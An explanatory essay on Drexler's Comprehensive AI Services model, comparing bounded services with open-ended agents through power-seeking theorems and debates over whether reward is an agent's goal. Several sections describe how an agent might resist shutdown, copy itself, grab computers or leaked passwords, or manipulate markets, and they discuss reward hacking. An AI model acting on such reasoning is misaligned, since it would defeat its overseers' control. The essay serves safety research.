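# Bounded AI Agents and Open-Ended Unified Agents in Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

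## The services model and the kind of agent it argues against

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which a large and growing collection of services has general ability, but no single system needs to have all of it. K. Eric Drexler (2019) set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report of about 200 pages from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford. Each service does a task for someone, such as translating a text, recognizing a face or steering a car. Some services develop new ones to meet needs that the existing services don't, so the collection can come to cover any task people want done.

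The report grew out of working papers that Drexler released as Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. He says he made only a modest effort to harmonize their terms before publication. The meanings of words such as "service" shift a little between the forty sections, which probably led to some of the later disagreement about what he claimed. He also presents the model both as a description of where AI development is heading and as a recommendation to keep it heading that way. Evidence that developers are building something else would count against the description but not against the recommendation.

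### The self-improving agent

Drexler set out to replace a picture of AI that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In the 1960s, Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers on AI risk placed this process inside one system, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that rewrites its own software, grows more capable with each round, and pursues its own goals in the world. Drexler calls this system the AGI agent. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and at the time the institute's director, examined the dangers of such a system at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

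Drexler reconstructs two reasons why people thought AGI agents were almost inevitable. Self-improving AI might produce them more or less unavoidably, or they might be so useful that developers could hardly resist building them.

Drexler answers the first by describing how engineers already improve AI. Research and development consists of many loosely coupled tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these requires universal competence. If AI eventually automates every human task, it will automate the tasks of AI research too, and each improvement will feed back into the tools that produce the next one. Progress could then accelerate without any program altering itself. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI will automate every human task, but Drexler's opponents share that assumption,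 since they fear a machine that outperforms people at everything. The argument shows that an intelligence explosion does not need a self-modifying agent, though somebody might still build one.

Drexler responds to the second reason by arguing that anyone who can order a new service for each new need would gain little from also having an AGI agent.

### Services, agents and training

Drexler defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another program. Translating a letter is one example. This definition sets no limit on how long a task runs or how much it consumes, though Drexler says elsewhere in the report that services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defines services by these bounds in a summary he posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in the month the report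 was published (Shah 2019, *Reframing Superintelligence*), and LessWrong's glossary does the same. If an investor set a program to enlarge a fortune without limit, the program would be performing a service under Drexler's definition but not under Shah's. The narrower definition is more useful here because Drexler's case for the safety of services depends on their being bounded.

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment to bring about some result. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way around the furniture is a simple example. A unified agent is a single system that combines general abilities with open-ended goals of its own, which it carries from one job to the next. The familiar example is a human being, who learns many trades and keeps the same ambitions through all of them. Drexler thinks unified agents resemble humans because theorists first developed the model of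 the rational agent as an idealized picture of human decision makers. His AGI agent is a unified agent that can also modify itself.

Much of the dispute concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour according to numerical scores called rewards. For example, a program might play a video game many thousands of times while the training algorithm strengthens the choices that led to more points. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. "Brake when the light ahead turns red" is part of a driver's policy. Training usually proceeds in episodes, which are single runs of the task with a start and an end, such as one game of chess. The algorithm adds up the rewards in each episode.

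An instrumental subgoal is an aim that serves many different final goals. Saving money, for example, helps both a person who wants a house and a person who wants to sail round the world.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can be combined with "more or less ...". If so, we can infer little or nothing about what a highly capable system is trying to achieve from its ability alone.

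His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. The aims he considers are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

Together, the two theses explain why a harmless-sounding goal might not keep a powerful agent harmless. The agent could resist being switched off merely because that would leave its work unfinished. Drexler accepts both theses and uses the first to limit the reach of the second. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then it can serve a goal that ends when a task ends, and pursuing long-term subgoals would take effort without helping to achieve it. His example is Google's translation system,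 which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, however intelligent it might become. He also points out that Bostrom wrote of "a wide range" of goals, rather than all goals, and included the condition that the agent's final goals "concern the future".

This argument is logically sound. The orthogonality thesis establishes that a highly intelligent system can have a bounded goal, but it doesn't show that the training methods developers actually use will produce such a system.

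### Two distinctions

Two separate contrasts run through Drexler's argument, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One difference between bounded and open-ended agents is in their goals. A bounded task has limits on its scope, duration and resources, and nothing that happens after it is completed counts towards success. An open-ended goal, such as increasing a bank balance indefinitely, can never be completed.

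The other concerns how the system is built. Developers can supply many abilities through separate systems that call on one another, or they can put them all into one system. In the classic picture, the AGI agent has open-ended goals and is also built as one system, so the two features can look like one. The table below separates them.

| | Separate services | One unified system |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded goals** | A translation program, a speech recognizer and a route planner, each of which stops when its job is done | A general language model that translates a page, answers a medical question and writes some code, and takes no aim from one request into the next |
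| **Open-ended goals** | A money-making operation that draws on separate forecasting, writing and trading services and never reaches a point at which it has earned enough | Drexler's AGI agent, with its abilities in one self-modifying system and goals that it pursues indefinitely |

All four combinations are conceivable, and some are familiar. An ordinary company belongs in the lower left because its departments do limited jobs while the firm as a whole may seek to grow indefinitely. Drexler remarks that organizations may be drawn towards the subgoals on Bostrom's list. He also describes an AI version, a system driven by reinforcement learning with full access to the internet, including other AI services, and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.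 Dividing the work among separate services would not by itself remove that danger.

The upper right is the combination that Drexler did not foresee. In a retrospective four years after publication, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years*, he wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, and that large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text, had shown how a single general technology could provide many different services. This counts against his forecast of how AI systems would be built, but it leaves open what kind of goals they would have, because a single model can still work on one limited request at a time.

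Shah drew nearly the same division after corresponding with Drexler about the summary. He asked first whether future systems would be modular and transparent or opaque and well integrated, and then whether the integrated ones would have the long-term goals of the classic AGI agent. He disagreed with Drexler on the first question but was much closer to him on the second, so someone can accept one half of the services model and reject the other. Shah thought modular systems would come first, and integrated ones would gradually replace them at any particular task once developers had enough computing power, data and model capacity, much as systems trained as a whole had overtaken hand-structured ones in computer vision and language processing. He also thought it reasonable to expect systems specialized for bounded tasks, which would not search broadly for long-term plans, but he still worried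 that training might produce a system that internally optimizes for a goal its developers did not intend.

### Agents inside the model

Drexler neither predicts nor calls for a world without AI agents, but he is commonly misread that way, and his phrasing encourages it. He calls his account of recursive improvement "non-agent-centric", writes that agency is "optional", and heads one section with the claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value. The sentence "CAIS suggests that we will not have AGI agents" in Shah's summary omits several of Drexler's qualifications.

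In the abstract, Drexler describes agents as "a class of service-providing products" rather than as necessary to drive progress. He writes in the overview that "people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world", and that the model of a rational agent with a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) will naturally fit some of them. He includes the development of stable, task-oriented agents in his list of what comprehensive services would supply. He treats self-driving cars as agents throughout, and Shah writes in his summary that agents trained by reinforcement learning on episodes count as services. The distinction that matters to Drexler is therefore between agents that perform a bounded task for a client and the unified agent with open-ended goals.

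Drexler argues that nobody needs a unified agent, not that one is impossible. In the same section, he predicts that AGI will "be realized unless actively prevented", because so many people want it built and because advanced services would make it easier to build. He is blunter in the retrospective, where he calls his reframing "additive rather than subtractive", says he assumes that concerns about agents are important, and expects a world in which dangerous superintelligent agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He adds that, judging by language models, general agentic systems may be reachable more directly than people had thought.

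A world of AI services would have its own dangers, which Drexler discusses in a section of the report. Advanced services could help people build dangerous agents, or help criminals and hostile states do deliberate harm. They could also disrupt employment, privacy and military security without anyone intending harm, or please users in ways that harm them, as addictive games already do. Services that interact closely might also begin to behave together like an agent that nobody designed. To counter these dangers, he suggests protective services, such as security systems and models that predict whether people would approve of a proposed action.

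Drexler wrote in his preface that the problem of what AI systems might choose to do looks relatively tractable, which shifts attention to what humans might choose to do with them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, objected to this emphasis in a comment on Shah's summary. He thought it divided the problem in the wrong way, and wanted researchers to ask how to design systems of humans and AI together to minimize the total risk. Shah replied that developers could add services to help with this, such as one that assesses how disruptive a new technology will be. Dai doubted that such services would arrive in time, because they depend on many simpler ones, which people would have first, along with whatever harm those permit. Shah conceded the point. The objection is serious for Drexler's position because his confidence that a world of services could contain later AGI agents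 also depends on the protective services being ready early enough.

Drexler writes that "there is no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and he says much the same about agents and non-agents. He thinks developers could branch off from services to AGI at many points, and he calls for a better understanding of the conditions under which a system becomes risky.

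## What makes a task bounded

Drexler lists the limits on a bounded task differently in different parts of his report. When discussing instrumental subgoals, he mentions scope and duration. When discussing how developers describe a job to a machine, he mentions purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects. Elsewhere he adds that remote and long-term effects should contribute nothing to the value the system optimizes. Together, these passages supply the four parts of the definition: scope, duration, resources and indifference to what happens after completion.

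### The four tests

A task's scope is how much of the world it concerns. A translator's job, for example, covers one text, and nothing outside that text counts as part of the result.

A bounded task must also be limited in duration, which means there is a point at which it is over. A task can be limited in scope and still lack such a point. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to maximize the length of its conversations. Each conversation involves only one user, but every further message counts as more success, so the objective has no stopping point.

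Resources are what the system may use during the task, such as computing time, money, materials and access to other machines. They need a separate limit because an agent can use unlimited resources even when its goal is limited. Drexler expects competition to impose much of this limit, since customers will leave a service that is too slow or too expensive.

The least obvious test of a bounded task is whether the agent is indifferent to what happens afterward. A builder who finishes a kitchen on time may still hope that it brings in more work, and so still cares about the job's effects. An agent with a bounded task places no value on the world after the task, so it has no reason to plan for the future, but also no reason to avoid leaving damage behind. Drexler proposes penalizing the system for side effects that people would mind, which requires reliably predicting what they would mind.

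The table applies the tests to five tasks.

| Task | Scope | Duration | Resources | Value placed on what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a sentence | One sentence in, one sentence out | Ends with the last word | A small allowance of computing time | None |
| Driving to an address | One car on the roads between two points | Ends on arrival, though traffic can delay it | One car and its fuel | None, provided that the car and everyone around it arrive unharmed |
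| Playing one game | The moves that the rules allow | Ends with the result | Limited only if someone sets a clock and a computing budget | None, unless the result counts towards a tournament |
| Designing an aircraft part | One part that meets a specification | Ends when the system delivers the design | A budget for computing, materials and tests | None if the score depends on predicted performance, decades if it depends on the actual service record |
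| Increasing a bank balance indefinitely | Anything that might affect the balance | Never ends | Unlimited, because the agent can spend its gains on making more | Everything, because there is no completion |

Drexler uses design engineering as his example of a planning task, and describes it as the use of finite materials, time and money for ends that are themselves bounded. The aircraft part is the hardest case because the customer wants it to last for decades, so it seems odd to call the designer indifferent to what happens after delivery. Whether the designer is indifferent depends on what the developers score. If they score the design on delivery, using a simulation of how the part would wear, the designer considers the future only to calculate that wear, and the task still ends when the design is ready. If they wait and score the designer on the part's real service record, the designer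 has a stake in decades of maintenance, accidents and airline decisions.

Drexler makes a similar point about advice. If developers reward an adviser for the results that follow, it has a reason to manipulate the client into taking the advice. They can remove that reason by rewarding it for how well things would go if the client took the advice. So the result of the fourth test can depend on a detail of the scoring that isn't clear from the task's name.

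### Bounded tasks need not be narrow

A narrow task draws on one subject or one kind of skill. Being narrow is different from being bounded, as translation and money-making show, but the two are easy to confuse because many familiar AI systems, such as chess programs, are both.

Drexler uses translation as his model of a bounded task, though it may require almost unlimited knowledge. A system that translated as well as the best people would have to understand human motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects. Drexler describes Google systems that had already moved in this direction. Google trained one on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and the same design, with little change, could handle twelve language pairs at once. Researchers found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the multilingual system, whatever language they were in. A later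 Google design divided its work among many specialized sub-networks and had 137 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

The system's task is to receive a text and return a translation. This knowledge, including a deeper knowledge of chemistry, helps it translate better without making the task longer or broader. Google's engineers didn't need a formal definition of translation to keep the system to its task, because the training examples, the scoring and the limits on computing defined the task implicitly.

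Maximizing money is the opposite case. Its subject is very narrow, since success is a single number, but the task never ends and puts no limit on the means. A system that knew only about finance could still fail all four tests. Drexler draws the same contrast when he warns that the broad understanding that helps a bounded service could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation pursuing unconstrained profit.

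Drexler also sometimes argues for narrowness. In a section on optimization, he compares AI systems to vehicles. Just as a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". He argues that developers will remove abilities a task doesn't need because those abilities use resources. General language models have since undermined this argument, but his argument about bounds doesn't depend on how much a system knows or how many things it can do.

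A bounded task can also contribute to a problem that lasts for generations. One of Drexler's examples is urban transport engineering. A city will always have transport problems, but a planner can finish a plan for a new line without caring who runs the trains afterwards.

### Why a short task makes long investments wasteful

In section 19 of his report, Drexler claims that pursuing Bostrom's longer-term subgoals during a bounded task would waste resources. He gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how the argument works and where it fails.

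Suppose that an agent makes one unit of some product per step. It can also spend its first 100 steps building equipment, during which it makes nothing, and then produce two units per step for the rest of the task. The equipment stands for any instrumental subgoal that costs effort now and helps later, such as gaining money or becoming more intelligent. If the task lasts T steps, with T greater than 100, the agent compares

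T units without the equipment, and 2(T − 100) units with it.

The second figure is larger only if T exceeds 200.

| Length of the task (steps) | Output without equipment | Output with equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 150 | 150 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 |

An agent with a 50-step task would be making a mistake if it started building. Unless more intelligence also shortened the building time, it would only help the agent recognize this sooner.

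More generally, if the preparation takes c steps and multiplies output by m, it is worthwhile only when T is greater than mc/(m − 1). With a hundredfold improvement instead of a doubling, the threshold in the example falls from 200 steps to about 101. The threshold never falls below c, however large the improvement, because preparation that outlasts the task can't contribute to it. This is the strongest part of Drexler's argument, since it holds even for an agent that could gain enormous power given enough time.

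The other three limits have similar effects. Suppose the limit is on scope instead of time, and the agent has to fill an order for N units as quickly as possible. It needs N steps without the equipment and 100 + N/2 steps with it, so building saves time only for orders of more than 200 units. This reason for restraint disappears if nobody cares how long the order takes. A price on resources further discourages building. In a 300-step task, the equipment raises output from 300 units to 400, so it is not worth building if the charge for it is more than 100 units.

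Indifference to the future matters when tasks follow one another. An agent with ten tasks of 60 steps each would never build the equipment if it considered each task separately. If it valued all ten together and could keep the equipment, building would raise its total output from 600 units to 1,000. It would produce nothing during the first task and 40 steps of the second so that it could produce more in the other eight.

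Researchers often study agents that have no deadline but value rewards less the further off they are. For each step of delay, the agent multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third as much as an immediate one. An agent that makes one unit per step forever has a total discounted output of 1/(1 − γ). If it builds the equipment, the total is 2γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ), because the doubled output starts 100 steps late. Building raises the total if γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than one half, which requires a discount factor above about 0.993. At 0.99, building would reduce the total from 100 to about 73. At 0.999, it would raise the total from 1,000 to about 1,810.

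Discounting is a weaker safeguard than a deadline. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would turn down equipment that doubled its output after a 100-step delay, but it would accept equipment that tripled it, since any multiplier above about 2.7 makes up for the delay. An agent whose task ends within 100 steps would turn down both. Heavy discounting makes an agent favor near-term rewards, but its goal remains open-ended, so it can still make a long investment if the payoff is large enough.

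### A theorem about keeping options open

The equipment example covers a single investment. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* what holds for most goals an agent might have. Rohin Shah, who had summarized Drexler's report, co-authored the paper.

The theorems concern optimal policies in Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite number of situations, called states, and of actions. Each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as the model allows, so the theorems assume an agent that always knows which state it is in and never makes a mistake.

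In their main example, an agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a shutdown state. It can never leave the room or state it enters. Each room has two spots. The agent can stay for ever at either spot on the right, but at only one on the left. Everything it can do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, where it also has an extra option. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards between matching spots makes going right strictly better. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, of all the ways to shuffle a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour the side with more options as favour the other side.

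They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is an average over reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward for being in s, and the fraction keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A spot in the right-hand room has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

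The discount factor determines which conclusions follow. At zero, the agent looks only at the next state, so if the rewards are independent random draws from the same distribution, going left and going right are equally likely to be best. At every discount factor, the side with fewer options is never optimal for more reward functions than the side with more options. But this result requires an exact match between the two sides, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy. Their broader result applies to agents that maximize average reward over an endless future, the limiting case in which the discount factor is 1. These agents care only about where they can settle permanently. Shutdown is one such place, and most environments offer several others, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, if we keep the maze and the ghosts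 but replace the score with an arbitrary one, staying alive is usually still the best policy, because a dead player can reach only the "game over" screen.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

The shutdown result applies to agents very unlike the ones Drexler defends. It concerns average reward over endless time, which isn't affected by rewards from the first thousand steps, even though those are the only rewards that matter to an agent with a thousand-step task. If a reward function gives no reward after a task is complete, every policy has the same long-run average of zero, so shutdown is as good as any other outcome. The theorem is therefore compatible with Drexler's argument, but it does show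 that bounded rewards are unusual, since shuffling the same rewards among the states would usually give the agent a reason to stay in operation. Turner and colleagues acknowledge, however, that developers don't choose rewards at random.

The main published criticism of the theorem is *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026). He first objects that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as wanting to disempower people. The theorem might explain how an agent that already wanted to disempower people would resist being stopped, but not why an agent would want to disempower them. Power in the formal sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent that hoped to save the whales would want that too.

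Thorstad's second objection is a counterexample that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than either room, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could then make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland to enter. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the reply that a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states, on which the conclusion about shutdown also depends.

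Finally, he argues that facts about shuffled rewards are little help in predicting what any particular agent will do, because an agent pursues its own goals, not rearranged versions of them.

These objections are convincing against using the theorem to forecast how real systems will behave. They are weaker against the underlying reason for avoiding shutdown, which doesn't depend on counting. An agent that values later results usually loses them if someone switches it off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence with a more general argument. According to the paper, such results are more likely to predict the behaviour of agents that have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

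Drexler and Thorstad dispute different steps of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Drexler denies that long-term subgoals help with a short task. Thorstad accepts that money and power help with many goals, but denies that an agent will therefore seek them by any means. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. His objection could apply to an agent with open-ended goals, but it requires the agent to have good values as well as useful ones, while Drexler's requires only that the agent stop caring once the task is done.

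### Subgoals that pay off within the task

The equipment in the example took 100 steps to build. If it took two steps and still doubled output, it would increase total output in any task longer than four steps. A software agent can obtain many useful things quickly. It can start a second copy of itself, rent more computers or use a password that someone left in a file, perhaps within minutes, which leaves plenty of time to benefit during a task that lasts an afternoon. A more capable agent may also need less time to acquire the same thing, so it could benefit even in a shorter task. Drexler applies his argument to any level of intelligence. The argument is correct for investments that take too long to help with the task, but greater intelligence can make some of those investments quick enough to help.

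Staying in operation often benefits an agent immediately. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and observes that survival helps a coffee-fetching agent only until it has fetched the coffee. If our agent has ten steps left and someone is about to switch it off, it will lose ten units of output, or only one if it can spend a single step preventing the shutdown. An agent that maximizes output will therefore resist shutdown even in a very short task, unless its instructions or training give it a reason not to. Drexler partly grants this, noting that service-providing systems typically avoid destroying themselves, as self-driving cars do. A short task makes survival less valuable and limits how long it matters, which reduces the agent's incentive to go to great lengths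 to protect itself but doesn't eliminate it.

The calculation also assumes that T is the horizon over which the agent itself counts results. A developer may assign a 50-step task, but the trained system may value something that continues after step 50. If so, the agent's own T is larger, and the equipment may seem worth building. Drexler expects optimization to prevent this, since developers can train systems to leave out wasteful actions and even wasteful planning. An agent that spent a 50-step task building equipment would produce nothing and score zero, so training would quickly discourage this behavior. But such training does much less to discourage a longer-term aim that doesn't lower the agent's score during the task.

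## Why agents trained to drive or play games count as services

A self-driving car chooses its own actions, and its developers may have trained it with millions of numerical rewards. It therefore resembles the agent that many writers on AI risk worry about, whose goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Drexler thinks the resemblance comes from treating the developers, the training software, and the policy it produces as one thing. He counts the trained driver as a service because it makes one trip at a time for a client, while the rewards and learning are part of the process that produced it.

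### How reward changes a policy

Developers first choose a task and a way to score it. For driving, they might give points for progress along the route and subtract points for leaving the lane. They then start a training system, which runs many copies of the policy in simulated or real traffic, records what each copy did and how it scored, and uses the records to calculate a better policy. After many rounds, the developers install the finished policy in cars.

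| Level | What it does | What the reward does there |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Choose the task, the scoring and the training method, and decide when to release the policy | They set it, and change it if they dislike the resulting behaviour |
| Training system | Runs the copies, records the results and adjusts the policy | It fixes the direction and size of each adjustment |
| Policy | Turns what the car observes into steering and braking | It shaped the policy during training and has no role afterwards |

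The policy acts, while the training system does the learning. In Drexler's words, "a trained agent learns nothing by acting". He adds that the training system gives out rewards rather than seeking them, and that running copies of the policy that collect them simply uses some of its resources.

One of the simplest training methods, REINFORCE, shows where the reward enters. After each action, the training system applies the rule

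new θ = θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | o)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, and π(a | o) is the probability that the policy takes action a when it observes o. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small number that scales each update. The last term, ∇ log π(a | o), is the direction in which to move θ to make action a more likely the next time the policy observes o.

Suppose a policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and brakes at a red light with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When θ is 0, it brakes half the time. If it brakes and receives a reward of 1, with α at 0.5, the rule raises θ to 0.25 and the probability of braking to about 56 per cent. A reward of 10 would have raised the probability to about 92 per cent. The reward, R, appears in the rule that changes the policy but not in the policy itself, so the car can brake correctly without receiving a score or containing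 any information about scores.

Reinforcement learning does not have to produce an agent. Drexler mentions researchers who used it to direct attention in image recognition and to design neural networks. A network design takes no actions, though rewards shaped it in much the same way as they shape an agent trained to drive.

### Driving with pooled experience

Drexler points out that self-driving cars learn from pooled experience, whereas each person learns to drive from the beginning. Each car sends records of its driving to a central development team, which trains one policy on the combined records and sends it back to all the cars. When he wrote, Tesla was producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and called this method "fleet learning".

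A fleet of N cars gathers experience N times as fast as a single car. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 10 million kilometres. A car that covers 20,000 kilometres a year would meet it about once in 500 years, so it could hardly learn from its own encounters. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would meet it about 200 times a year. The developers also pay for the training only once, so the cost per car is 1/N of the total.

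Pooling also reduces the burden of supervision. A car that needed human advice in every situation new to it would exhaust its owner, but if advice given to one car serves all of them, each owner seldom has to help. Drexler calculates that if developers correct a new error as soon as one car makes it, any particular car has at most about a 1 in N chance of being that car. This bound depends on quick correction. In the example above, if the repair took a month, about 17 cars would run into the hazard first.

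Central training also lets developers test a new policy before releasing it. A car that altered its own policy on the road would gradually diverge from the tested version. Drexler thinks that cars learning only from their own experience couldn't compete in performance or safety, so in this case commercial pressure favours the arrangement that is easier to control. But an error the tests miss reaches every car at once.

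Some useful experience is too rare on the road for even a large fleet of cars to collect enough of it. Drexler's example is a child chasing a ball, which drivers seldom see but people at playgrounds see often. He therefore expected developers to combine reinforcement learning with separately trained components, such as a general model of human behaviour, instead of training one system end to end on driving alone.

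Drexler can accept an agent as capable as an expert driver because learning is pooled across the fleet. A car does not improve its own policy from one trip to the next, so it accumulates no skill of its own. The fleet and its development team accumulate skill indefinitely, but people at the company decide how to use it. A driving system can therefore improve year after year even though each of its policies does a bounded job.

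### Scores that don't add up

Drexler argues against taking the word "reward" to mean something that the agent values. His example comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where researchers trained agents to play many Atari video games. The games' scoring systems differ greatly, and the researchers found that they couldn't put the scores on a common scale and add them together. They had to keep adjusting the scores for different games and stages of training.

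Under the update rule, if one game gives 1 point for a success and another gives 1,000, a success in the second game changes the policy a thousand times as much. Training would then improve play in the second game and barely improve play in the first. Dividing the second game's scores by 1,000 corrects the imbalance.

If the scores were utilities, the same correction would change the agent's preferences. A utility function determines how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. An agent that maximized raw points would give up 999 successes in the first game for one success in the second. After the correction, it would give equal weight to a success in either game. Developers can ignore these trades because they only want a policy that plays both games well and never require the agent to trade success in one for success in the other.

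Two other common practices support the same point. Developers often use "reward shaping", giving extra points for steps towards a goal, such as approaching a key that opens a door. Nobody values the approach itself, and the points only help the training system find the way to the door. Training systems also make some copies of an agent try moves that look bad, because the results improve later policies. Those copies score lower than they could have, which would make little sense if an agent's purpose were to maximize its own score.

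This is convincing as an account of what reward is in current practice. It shows that valuing reward is not part of the definition of a policy, whereas the theorem about keeping options open assumed an agent that maximizes reward perfectly. It does not settle what a particular policy pursues, since training could still produce one that values reward.

### Curious agents and life goals

Driving and Atari games have fairly clear measures of success. People also want machines that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen or on a building site, where nobody can list in advance everything that counts as success. Researchers train agents for such settings more loosely. They may reward an agent for finding new experiences, which Drexler calls curiosity, so that it tries actions that could be useful for many later goals. They may also let it model its surroundings and test plans in that model before acting,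 which he calls imagination. Agents can also imitate human demonstrations or videos from the internet.

Drexler reports that many researchers saw a conflict between this open-ended training and a model built on bounded services. He expects the training to continue anyway, because human-like skills are valuable and human-like learning may prove necessary for general learning ability. He answers that skills and goals are separate things to learn. Learning carpentry, cooking and Spanish gives someone three skills, but not an ambition to become rich or famous. He argues that life goals likewise "do not emerge directly or naturally" from learning even an unlimited range of bounded tasks.

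Drexler thinks we expect open-ended unified agents to emerge because every general learner we know is an animal. Animals evolved under competition, learn from individual experience and live as one continuous body, but an AI system need not do any of these things.

This undermines one reason for expecting a curious agent to develop life goals, but it is weaker evidence that the agent will have only the goals its developers intended. Rewards for novelty strengthen whatever behaviour led to novelty, so an agent might keep exploring after deployment, even if its developers wanted exploration only to aid training.

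Drexler also argues that if open-ended training did produce an opaque agent with troublesome goals, developers could use its abilities to build compact systems that kept the general learning ability and left out the dangerous knowledge and goals. Extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it from experience. But the developers would have to recognize the problem first and keep control of the original agent while they worked. Drexler accepts that human-like skills bring special risks whatever the agent's goals, because they make AI useful in war and political manipulation.

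### Turner's argument about reward

Drexler briefly distinguished reward from an agent's goals in 2019, and Alex Turner argued for the distinction at greater length in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He argues that reinforcement learning probably won't make reward a trained agent's main goal.

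Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the result, such as those for recognizing rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns what the button does. Its training has never strengthened a habit of acting to get the button pressed, so this knowledge alone gives the robot no motive to press it.

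Turner argues that training an agent by selecting for high reward need not make it want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in its surroundings, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the object and seeking red things. He also points to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main conscious aim. He thinks mathematical proofs that some algorithms end up maximizing reward don't settle the question, because they assume that the agent tries every possibility, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

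Another of his arguments is less favorable to Drexler. Turner says an intelligent robot that wanted rubbish put away would avoid the button, because pressing it could change what the robot wanted and leave the rubbish where it was. Keeping one's goals unchanged is one of the subgoals Bostrom lists. Here, that subgoal only makes sense for a robot that cares about rubbish in the future, and such a robot already has the kind of goal Drexler hopes to avoid.

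Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually score higher by choosing actions it expected to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training would tend to favour pursuing reward. He thought that trying to complete the task could survive training only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition.

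Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that the order of events matters. In the first few examples, reward and task completion may coincide so closely that the agent comes to value the task. If it is capable enough by the time the two diverge, it may avoid experiences that would change what it values. Turner had said that an agent wouldn't try to maximize reward, but Byrnes still preferred to say that it "won't necessarily" do so. Lukas Finnveden thought this story less plausible when reward differs slightly from the intended task almost all the time. When people rate a system's answers, for example, it can nearly always get slightly more reward by predicting what the raters will like. Byrnes answered that other features of training could outweigh this small advantage.

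Finnveden's case is more relevant to language models, since developers often score them with human raters or imperfect automatic tests. The algorithm also matters. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that, like REINFORCE, adjust a policy directly without planning in a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a LessWrong question, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that predicts the reward from each possible action and picks the action with the highest. Its policy includes a calculation of reward, so Drexler's distinction between the two no longer holds. Some of his own imaginative agents, which plan with a learned model, may belong to this class.

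### Language models that follow their graders

Turner originally assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, when its main goals took shape. He withdrew this argument in a follow-up essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, because language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen their existing thoughts about it. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that they won't arise spontaneously. He also warns against taking every case of cheating as evidence for them, since a model that finds an unintended way to pass a test may not be optimizing for the reward signal itself.

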